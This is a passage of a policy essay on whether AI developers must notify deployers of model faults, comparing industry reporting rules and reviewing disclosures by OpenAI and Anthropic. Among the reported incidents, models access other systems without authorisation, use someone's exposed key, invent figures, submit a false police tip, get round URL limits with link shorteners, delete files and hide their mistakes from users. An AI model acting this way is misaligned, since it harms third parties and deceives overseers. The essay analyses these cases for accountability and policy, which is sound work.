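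Both bills are marked "perhaps" because it is unclear whether a model that loses track of an instruction is out of control. Moran's bill covers a model that is "attempting" to undermine human control. A developer could argue that a model that loses track of an instruction is merely unreliable and isn't attempting anything. But an unapproved payment would cost a deployer the same either way. Ventilator makers have less room for this argument because their reporting test depends on the harm a malfunction could cause.

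Article 20 will not fully close this gap when it takes effect in December 2027. The provider of the recruitment software will have to tell employers if it has reason to think its system breaches the Act, but it did not train the model and may have no way to discover the fault. Article 25 will require the software provider and the model's developer to agree in writing on the information and technical help the software provider needs to comply. Whether the developer must report faults without being asked may then depend on how well the software provider's lawyers draft that agreement. The other forty-nine businesses will gain nothing from either article unless they too supply or use a high-risk system.

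In the United States, a deployer would have to rely on more general law. Merken and Scarcella explain that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that conceals known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards. That might apply if the developer kept advertising that its model always asks for approval. A court hearing a failure-to-warn claim might also consider the federal agencies' voluntary practices, which, according to National Law Review, will probably become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. But those practices would be of little help to this deployer, because they do not call for the developer to notify it.

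A deployer's most direct protection is a contract that obliges the developer to report faults, but many existing contracts seem inadequate. A NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, attended by more than 400 people from government, industry and research, identified a need for stronger contract terms on notifying customers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

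## How AI developers decide what to disclose

Where neither a law nor a contract requires a notice, the AI developer decides whether to tell deployers about a fault. OpenAI has published two procedures for deciding what to disclose. One covers incidents that it may have to report by law, and leads to a report to the authorities. The other, adopted in September 2026, covers other misbehaviour by its models and leads to a public post, which deployers will see only if they look for it.

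### OpenAI's incident procedure

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. It summarises an internal response plan with four stages:

1. **Detection.** The first sign of an incident may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's support ticket, a regulator or the press.
2. **Triage.** Staff decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident and how severe it is, and alert the relevant teams.
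3. **Investigation.** Response teams contain the incident and look for its root cause, scope and impact. Longer-term repairs follow.
4. **External reporting.** The company works out whether a law requires a report and whether any other outreach is "advisable". It sends the reports that the law requires to the "appropriate authorities".

OpenAI does not say who judges severity or who approves a report. It makes one of its companies responsible for complying in the United States and OpenAI Ireland responsible in the EU. OpenAI Ireland's board oversees the largest risks there. American nuclear law instead puts the duty on individual directors and officers, whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine.

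This procedure mentions customers as a source of complaints but does not include a step for warning them. Suppose OpenAI's staff found the fault described earlier, in which a model on long tasks stops asking for approval before it makes a payment. They could log the fault, rate it and trace its cause, then correctly conclude that no law required a report. The fifty deployers would hear about the fault only if someone thought it advisable to tell them.

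Google DeepMind and Anthropic designed their main safety policies more for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons, than for faults. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils approve the response when a model approaches a danger threshold. The company aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious, uncontrolled risk to public safety, and may consider telling other organisations. The mid-2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the final decision on releasing a model to the chief executive and a designated officer. Anthropic also promised to notify a US government body when a model needed more than the basic protections. A deployer can learn little from these policies about who would tell it if an AI agent started deleting files.

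### The German wiki

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode.

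Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki posts for weeks and had kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. A spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI said it had handled the breach as a security incident, for which it had a standard procedure. It had regarded the wiki posts as *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developer or user intended, and as similar to examples it had already published.

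OpenAI said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had already signed such a standard, the EU Code of Practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. But The Next Web conceded that thousands of posts on a dormant wiki do not clearly fit either category, and that reports under the Code go to regulators, not the public.

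OpenAI's argument about the rules therefore had some merit, but it could have told the wiki's owner or the public what had happened without a rule requiring it to. It classed the event as a research finding, which had no deadline, and this affected how quickly it acted. Similarly, a warning at Babcock and Wilcox was sent as a memo and did not get the evaluation that a formal safety concern would have received.

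### Six incidents and three tracks

OpenAI published its new framework on 16 September, along with reports on six incidents. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*) because it had often waited to combine several cases into one report. It now intends to publish reports even when it has not fully fixed the behaviour.

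Any employee can flag a case. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate it further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that an employee who wants a case disclosed and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. Each case goes on one of three tracks:

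| Track | Cases | Target for a public report |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Those that need little more investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Those that need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, generally involving third parties | No fixed date |

The Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The cases most likely to have affected outsiders therefore have no deadline, whereas European medical device rules set the shortest deadlines for the gravest events. OpenAI's reason is that publishing details too early could expose a victim's weaknesses to other attackers. It may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, and the slowest track can include notifying third parties, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI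 launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. But this risk is a weaker reason to delay privately warning a deployer that might face the same problem.

The six reports came much later than the new targets would allow. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered several of the incidents. On 25 May, OpenAI found that a model that had been asked for a California county's earnings figures had used someone else's exposed access key without permission. When that failed, the model invented the figures. OpenAI published this case 114 days later. If the 12-day target had applied from discovery, the report would have been due on 10 June.

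OpenAI found another case on the same day. A model had worked out a correct list of large lakes but needed a web page to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. This seems to be an incident that Fried and Sabin date to October 2025. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to notice it and almost four more to publish it. The new targets address only the delay between noticing an incident and publishing it.

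An appeal to senior leadership also helps only if the leaders are willing to listen. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report, describes emails that two employees sent months before the Hugging Face breach to top executives, the same people who would now hear an appeal. The employees warned that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to them, the executives added no safeguards and replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates. A spokesperson said that OpenAI took such concerns seriously but needed to move faster on security.

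### Anthropic and the false police tip

Anthropic describes its models' behaviour in a *system card* with each release and in risk reports every three to six months. In 2026 it also began publishing separate, more frequent reports. Several of these were about events the company had taken months to find.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its AI model, Claude, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The company found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test, but the scan missed some relevant ones. Anthropic noticed this in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from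 January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found no further incidents as serious as the first four. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected. The fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and a request from outside the company helped uncover it.

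Anthropic disclosed a set of less serious cases on 9 October. Its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and working around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations in the report, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

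Claude sent the 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website, and officials did not consider them, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language summary of a Bloomberg report.

In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page asked the public for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Claude filled in the form as if it were a witness who remembered seeing "someone matching the description", though the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but not submitting forms. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic thought Claude had been producing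 sample text and had not meant to deceive anyone. The police website's spam filter caught the message, so no investigator acted on it.

Claude sent a false homicide tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to discover the tip and nine more to tell the police. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by only eight days. To address the 72 days before discovery, a rule would have to make developers check their records promptly or keep test models off live websites. Anthropic has since cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations.

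The October report was also useful to deployers whose systems were unharmed. Some of Anthropic's web-reading tools limit the length of web addresses, partly to block prompt injection. Several models, including Claude Opus 5, used free link-shortening services to get round the limit. A deployer that relied on a similar limit could learn from the report that the limit might not work.

### Faults in models that customers already use

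Most of these incidents happened in tests. A deployer is at greater risk from a fault in the model it already uses, and the two best-known examples from 2025 show how such faults become known.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. It also endorsed users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical essay, attributes this behavior to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

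On 2 May, OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly "off" before release. The company had no specific test for flattery, and it gave more weight to trial users who liked the update. It had not announced the change in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Business customers learned of the fault as everyone else did, from their own use, social media, or posts by the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

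Three faults in Anthropic's computing systems made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One sent requests to wrongly configured servers from 5 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Another put stray Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The faults were hard to recognise because Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that customers complained about. The company opened an investigation in late August, made most of the repairs in the first half of September and published a detailed explanation on 17 September.

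Unlike the plants with the sticking relay, some deployers noticed these faults before the supplier did. But each saw only the bad answers it received and could not tell whether a fault or a badly worded request had caused them, while Anthropic could compare complaints from all its customers.

| Fault or incident | When it began | When the developer recognised it | When it told those affected or the public |
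|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 | 27 April | 27 April, with a fuller account on 2 May |
| Degraded Claude answers | 5 August 2025 | Late August | Full account on 17 September |
| File uploaded to create a citation | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October |

OpenAI was quickest when disclosing the fault that millions of people could see. Few or no people outside the company saw the incidents in tests, so a developer that took months to disclose them faced little pressure.

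A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also repair it for all its customers at once, whereas the relay supplier needs someone at each plant to replace a part. Even after the repair, a deployer needs a notice giving the dates of the fault so that it can recheck the work the model did between those dates, such as code it wrote or job applicants it rejected.

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI disclosed a training error. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on the community site Skool, summarises the announcement. AI developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or penalises that reasoning, the model may learn to hide those intentions. OpenAI had accidentally rewarded or penalised the reasoning of several models it had already released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, but found no clear sign that their reasoning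 had become harder to monitor. OpenAI evaluated and cleared the error, as Boeing did with its missing 737 MAX alert, but OpenAI published its finding.

By July, users of the newer GPT-5.6 were reporting that it had deleted files and whole databases without permission. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-summarised entry in a public database of AI incidents, notes that OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand. Customers therefore had some notice, but a general warning issued with a product is less useful than a message telling them that the harm has occurred and what to do about it.

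OpenAI took 69 days to publish another finding that could have helped these customers. On 9 July it discovered that versions of GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden mistakes from users during training. The models had inserted instructions to hide mistakes into the summaries they used to continue long tasks. The released model may not have behaved the same way, but a deployer investigating why its files had vanished would have had reason to distrust the model's account if it had known about the finding.

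Anthropic faced a backlash from customers in June 2026 because it had deliberately degraded some of Claude Fable 5's answers without telling the people who received them. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Because the change was deliberate, Anthropic did not have to detect or diagnose a defect and only had to decide whether to tell customers.

OpenAI now gives deployers one kind of direct warning, a flag from its monitoring system. Before or during risky actions, such as deleting data, the system checks whether an agent has understood its instructions, and it can stop the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a flag means only that someone should review what the agent did. The system can miss problems, so OpenAI advises deployers to keep requiring human approval for important actions. Each flag concerns one conversation at one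 deployer. If the same fault appeared at all fifty deployers, OpenAI would be in the best position to see the pattern, and deployers would need a separate notice about it.

### What outside evaluators may publish

An outside evaluator with access to a developer's records can question its decision to keep a finding private. Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

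Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

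A stricter rule applies to what Apollo learns from conversations with employees. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Suppose an engineer mentioned the fault that makes a model skip payment approvals. Apollo could reproduce the fault in its own tests and publish the result, if the tests fell within the agreed scope. It would find it harder to establish independently that managers had known about the fault for two months.

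The other three agreements are also limited. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, although it had also asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues it falls well short of Altman's promise, because none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

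In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff at the independent evaluator METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but cannot stop METR from publishing a report. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights.

All these terms concern public reports. Deployers may learn about a type of failure from a report published at the end of a four-month project, but it comes too late to replace a prompt notice about a fault in a model they are using.

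### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face breach. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute that month.

OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers rejected this account and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that doing so was his job. In a letter, the three warned that how OpenAI explained the dismissals might discourage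 other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Balesni later said that evaluators were bargaining with OpenAI that same week for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them far more. Mowshowitz reports that all three researchers think the November agreements make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict what staff share, since details of a security weakness could help an attacker, and the researchers have a reason to defend their conduct. But both accounts concern the handling of information, and Korbak's involves an evaluator that OpenAI itself brought in. Other employees may now be unsure what they can safely tell an evaluator. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by publishing the rules it says the three broke, with examples of what staff may share.

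## Whether AI developers should owe deployers notice, and how a duty could work

Outside evaluators and employees may reveal a developer's finding, but neither has to notify deployers of it. A duty to give notice would fall on the developer, which has both the finding and the customer list.

Suppose a developer sells fifty businesses an agent that ends each long task with a list of the checks it has run. On a Monday, day 0, an engineer there finds that in 2 percent of long tasks the list includes a check the agent never ran. One deployer, which writes software for hospital pharmacies, has used the agent for 5,000 long tasks, mostly changes to code that calculates drug doses, so about 100 of its lists are false. If one in twenty of the skipped checks would have caught a mistake, about five mistakes have gone into the pharmacies' software.

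The developer repairs the agent on Thursday, day 3, and tells nobody. The agent's new reports are accurate, but the five mistakes remain in the software and the deployer has no reason to look for them.

### The case for a duty

If the other forty-nine deployers have used the agent as much, it has made about 5,000 false reports in 250,000 tasks. The developer can measure that pattern. A deployer that reran the checks on 20 of its past tasks would have a 67 percent chance of finding no false reports. If it found one, it might reasonably assume the error was an isolated mistake.

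Deployers cannot make up for this by inspecting the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for US state legislatures, only the developers of the most powerful models have practical access to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that even firms that modify a model may lack the information they need to find the risks they have created, and that the original developer is unlikely to foresee every risk from other firms' changes. A notice would combine the developer's knowledge that the agent skipped checks with the pharmacy software firm's knowledge of which checks concerned drug doses.

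The model bill also states that developers routinely use contracts to disclaim liability and shift it to deployers, who have limited ability to test the model. The institute, which wants stricter liability, gives no figures for how common such terms are. Developers who use them have less reason to warn anyone. In the earlier calculation, halving a supplier's share of the harm doubled how likely a defect had to be before a warning was worth its cost to the supplier.

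Without a common duty, a large bank might negotiate a contract that requires notice, but a small software firm will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms. A common duty would also spare the developer from checking each finding against many different contract clauses. The practical obstacles that made American courts cautious about warnings after a sale hardly exist when a model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer has an account for every deployer.

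### Objections to a duty

A relay with the wrong coating is defective because it departs from its specification, but general-purpose models have no agreed specification, so a developer could fairly ask what would count as a defect. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus even on what an AI "incident" was. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *flaw* as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. That definition suits a system for collecting reports, but a duty to notify customers of every such flaw could cover almost any bad answer.

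However, a product can be defective without departing from a specification. The cultivator that fell on Leo Lovick matched its drawings, and the American test for reporting a device malfunction depends on the harm the malfunction could cause. An agent that claims to have run a check it never ran contradicts any reasonable description of what it does. The objection is stronger for matters of degree, such as how much flattery is too much, and a duty to notify would have to leave these to judgment or exclude them.

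Deployers can still have work to do once a hosted model is working properly again, although developers can argue otherwise. The repair on day 3, for example, leaves the 100 earlier results uncorrected. Some corrections also disrupt deployers' own products. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) warned in *Deployment corrections* that withdrawing a model could break the applications other firms had built on it. A notice adds little only when a fault has no lasting effects, as when a model briefly responds too slowly.

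The risk of misuse is a better reason for delay. A *jailbreak* is a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, and if a developer described one to thousands of deployers, the details would soon reach people who wanted to use it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) recommends the practice that software security firms developed for this problem, in which the finder tells affected companies privately and gives them a limited time to repair the weakness before publishing. The paper recommends keeping harmful outputs and full prompts secret but allowing a general description later.

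Deployers need to know that a safeguard has failed so that they can add their own filter or suspend a feature, but they seldom need the jailbreak prompt itself. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, its policy on weaknesses it finds in other people's software, includes a similar step. When a pattern affects many projects, the company aims to notify them before the finding becomes public. The false checks are easier to disclose than a jailbreak because an attacker would gain little from learning about them.

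Developers find many flaws, and deployers could start to ignore notices about them. But a developer can see which versions and features each customer has used, so it can target its notices more precisely than a relay maker can. If it confirmed 300 flaws a year, and one in twenty affected a version and feature that the typical deployer had used, that deployer would receive 15 notices a year. The developer could send urgent notices immediately and collect the rest in a monthly list.

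With *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, the developer does not know every user. O'Brien and colleagues left these models out of their framework because developers could not enforce restrictions on them, but a developer can give notice without controlling the model. It could post the notice on the download page and let users subscribe to updates, and companies that host the model could forward it to their customers. Deployers who run their own copies need the notice more, because the developer cannot repair those copies. If the pharmacy software firm ran its own copy of the agent, it would keep receiving false reports until it installed a corrected version.

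Finally, a notice could become evidence in a lawsuit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives companies a reason not to answer reports of jailbreaks, and they quote legal scholars' warning that a developer's record of a risk "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Understaffing could explain the lack of a further reply just as well as fear of lawsuits.

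Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk of sending a notice or increase the risk of staying silent. Moran's bill in Congress would do the first by limiting the use of reports as evidence. GovAI recommends piloting legal protections, known as safe harbours, for firms that report early and candidly. The Future of Life Institute's bill would instead require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer could not produce them, a court could assume that the missing records would have counted against it.

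Silence is also risky under existing law. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a lack of reasonable care, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. An email to fifty deployers likewise takes little effort compared with the harm from five errors in drug doses, so a court might fault a developer for not sending one, even if no other developer sends such notices.

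### What the proposals would give deployers

O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 plan for dealing with dangers that appear after a model's release includes notices to customers. In one of their hypothetical cases, a developer discovers that people are using its model for cyberattacks and political destabilisation, so it limits the number of prompts per hour. It emails all its customers about the limit and individually contacts those with safety-critical uses to arrange backup systems. The plan was for catastrophic risks, so it would probably not cover the false checks. Its notices also mainly explain changes to the service, whereas the pharmacy software firm needs to know which past results to recheck.

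The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) has the most detailed timetable of the current proposals. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented a draft on 4 August, about two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft for the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations.

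According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report when an AI system:

- accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information; or
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

Members would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, believing that an environment was simulated would not excuse a failure to report, so Anthropic could not have used that explanation for the break-ins during its hacking tests.

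Under the draft, members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible. They would have 72 hours to tell customers about a "credible" data exposure, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and four business days to send the exchange a confidential report. The draft also calls for a wider advisory within 14 days, a preliminary public report within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. The advisory might reach deployers that the incident had not yet affected.

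SAFE would be voluntary, and the largest developers have not joined the alliance behind it. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not members. Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, said that hundreds of companies were waiting for approval to join. Deployers using a model from one of those four developers would gain little from SAFE unless that developer took part.

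The Future of Life Institute's bill comes closest to a legal duty to warn deployers. A court could find a model defective under the bill if the developer knew or should have known of a risk and did not give deployers adequate warnings or instructions to avoid the harm. The bill would also cancel any contract term that made a deployer cover the developer's liability under the act. But it sets no deadline for a warning, and a court would consider whether the warning was adequate only after someone was harmed and sued.

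The bill would work through each state's existing product liability law, so limits such as the economic loss doctrine would presumably still apply. A patient injured by a wrong dose could sue, but the pharmacy software firm might have no claim for the cost of rechecking its work, just as the Straights could not recover in tort for their broken sprayer. The firm could also be jointly liable to the patient, which gives it another reason to want an early warning.

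GovAI's September 2026 brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, and for developers to preserve specified data, fix the failures and share the lessons across the industry. None of its seven recommendations is specifically for notice to deployers. Deployers might benefit from the shared lessons, but there would be no set timetable for receiving them.

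*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a system in which most information would flow to developers rather than from them. It recommends that outside evaluators send developers standard flaw reports. Developers would protect those evaluators from legal action and run disclosure programmes to coordinate the response to flaws that affect many models. FLARE-AI, a follow-up project, is a free tool that turns one submission into a standard report for several developers, incident databases and security coordinators. Longpre and colleagues found that the organisations that receive flaw reports do not normally pass them on, a gap that FLARE-AI addresses.

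Kierans and colleagues focus on records, independent audits and limits on liability for developers that obtain a safety certificate. They want developers to disclose a system's limitations in detail, but do not propose a duty to tell deployers about faults found later.

| Proposal | Would it cover a defect that has harmed nobody? | What would deployers receive? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Notice of restrictions, and help with backup systems | When the developer acts |
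| *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* | Yes | Whatever a disclosure programme passes on | No deadline |
| Kierans and colleagues | Yes, if the developer documents it | Information about the system's limitations | No deadline |
| SAFE draft | Only certain near misses | Notice of an exposure, and a wider advisory | 72 hours and 14 days |
| GovAI | Near misses | Lessons shared across the industry | No deadline |
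| Future of Life Institute | A court would consider it only after harm | A warning, if the threat of liability prompts one | No deadline |

No proposal in the table would require a developer to tell deployers, by a fixed date, about a defect that has not yet caused an incident.

### The false checks under existing tests

Suppose a legislature extended each industry's rule to AI developers without changing the test. For simplicity, no public holidays fall in the period.

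**Nuclear.** The false reports are a deviation if the contract requires an accurate list of checks. If the engineer's write-up is complete on day 0, the developer has until day 60 to decide whether the fault could create a substantial safety hazard. It may not be able to tell, because it does not know that one customer uses the agent for drug doses. Under the unable-to-evaluate route, it would have to notify the deployers by day 7 if it admitted this at once, or by day 67 if it waited until the evaluation deadline. If it instead confirmed a defect on day 60, it would have to tell the regulator by day 69 but would not have to tell the deployers.

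The unable-to-evaluate route suits general-purpose models especially well because their developers often do not know how customers use them. But a developer could avoid that route by assuming a harmless use, as with the relay.

The American aviation list of thirteen occurrences includes nothing like a false report of a check. Lawmakers could write a new list for AI, but they might include deleted files and unauthorised payments and still miss this fault. If they did include it, the developer would have to tell the regulator within 24 hours of its decision, but the decision itself would have no deadline, and deployers would still depend on a voluntary letter.

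The European rule for component suppliers would help the pharmacy software firm more, because the firm builds the agent's work into its own product. The developer would have to tell the firm about the false reports before anyone had judged the danger.

**Medical devices.** A false report about dosing code could well lead to serious injury if it happened again, while one about an advertisement would not. If the developer knew about the pharmacy work, it would owe the regulator a malfunction report by day 30. The repair on day 3 would also count as a correction, which the developer would have to report to the regulator by day 17 under the American rule. The regulator would then know about the silent repair, but the deployers still might not. Under the European rule, the developer would have to tell the deployers without delay.

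**SAFE.** The agent did not break into anything or leak data, so the fault does not clearly fit the events that members would have to report. The developer could probably submit it anyway, because the confidential channel would also take "agent misbehavior", according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). If the developer learned on day 10 that a skipped check had left patients' records open to outsiders, it would have until day 13 to tell the affected customers and until day 16 to report to the exchange. The five errors in drug doses could do more harm, but would not clearly trigger either deadline.

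| Rule applied to the agent | What the regulator or exchange must receive | What the deployers must receive |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, if the developer cannot judge the fault | Nothing | Notice by day 7 at the earliest deadline, or day 67 at the latest |
| Nuclear, if it confirms a defect on day 60 | First notice by day 69, full report by day 97 | Nothing |
| US aviation | A report 24 hours after the developer's decision, if the list covers the fault | Nothing |
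| European aircraft parts | Nothing under the duty between firms | Notice of the possible departure, with no fixed deadline |
| US medical devices | Correction report by day 17, malfunction report by day 30 | Nothing |
| European medical devices | Incident report by day 15, and normally a draft of the customer notice | Notice without delay once the developer decides on the repair |
| SAFE draft | Nothing clearly required unless data is exposed | Nothing clearly required unless data is exposed |

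### Choices in drafting a duty

#### What counts as a defect

A test based on the developer's own documentation would be easy to apply. If the developer promises in its manual that the list of checks will be accurate, a false list is a defect. But the developer could protect itself by adding a warning that the agent may make mistakes. A fixed list of reportable faults is harder to evade, but lawmakers will not foresee every fault. A test based on possible harm covers unforeseen faults, but the developer has to guess how deployers use the model. A drafter could combine these tests by covering any fault that either contradicts what deployers have been led to expect or could cause serious harm in a use the developer permits.

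The rule must also specify how to count intermittent faults. A fault that occurs in one task out of 10,000 would probably not appear in a deployer's 5,000 tasks, but would appear about 25 times in the 250,000 tasks of all fifty deployers. If the threshold for notice is based on each customer's risk, a fault that is important across the group could go unreported. Basing it on the total would produce more notices, most of them to deployers with nothing to correct.

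#### When the clock starts

Suppose the engineer noticed a single false report three weeks before measuring the 2 percent rate. If any employee's awareness started the clock, as it does for devices, a 30-day deadline would expire on day 9, and delaying the measurement would not extend it. But a single odd answer is weak evidence, and developers see many of them. If every automated flag counted as awareness, Anthropic's first scan of its transcripts would have started the clock 9.2 million times.

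If the time limit for notice started when staff finished a written report, the developer would have firmer evidence but also an incentive to delay the report. A middle course is to start it when staff first reproduce the fault or measure how often it occurs, and separately require them to follow up credible signs of serious harm within a set time. SAFE's standard of a "credible" exposure allows action before anyone is certain, but it covers only data that may already have leaked.

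#### Who decides

The best argument for letting the developer's internal review body judge the fault is that it can examine the model and its logs. However, it has a conflict of interest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how developers grade jailbreaks against unpublished criteria, so one company may treat a finding as trivial while another puts it in its highest category. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the leading developers, and even those companies dispute how serious its findings are and set their own timetables for repairs.

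Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to grade jailbreaks, notify every affected developer and coordinate publication. They cite the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software weaknesses since 1988. Such a body would be less tempted than a developer to play down a fault, and could notice when several models shared it. But it would need expert staff and access to the models, and could delay an urgent warning.

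A common scale for rating defects might help whoever decides whether notice is due. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has published one for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. That scale would not cover a false report of a software test.

Deployers can best judge what the fault means for their own work. The law could therefore let the developer judge whether the fault is real and how often it happens, but require it to let deployers judge the consequences whenever it does not know how they use the model. This would follow the nuclear rule for suppliers that cannot evaluate a deviation, except that the developer, unlike a nuclear supplier, could not assume that the use is harmless.

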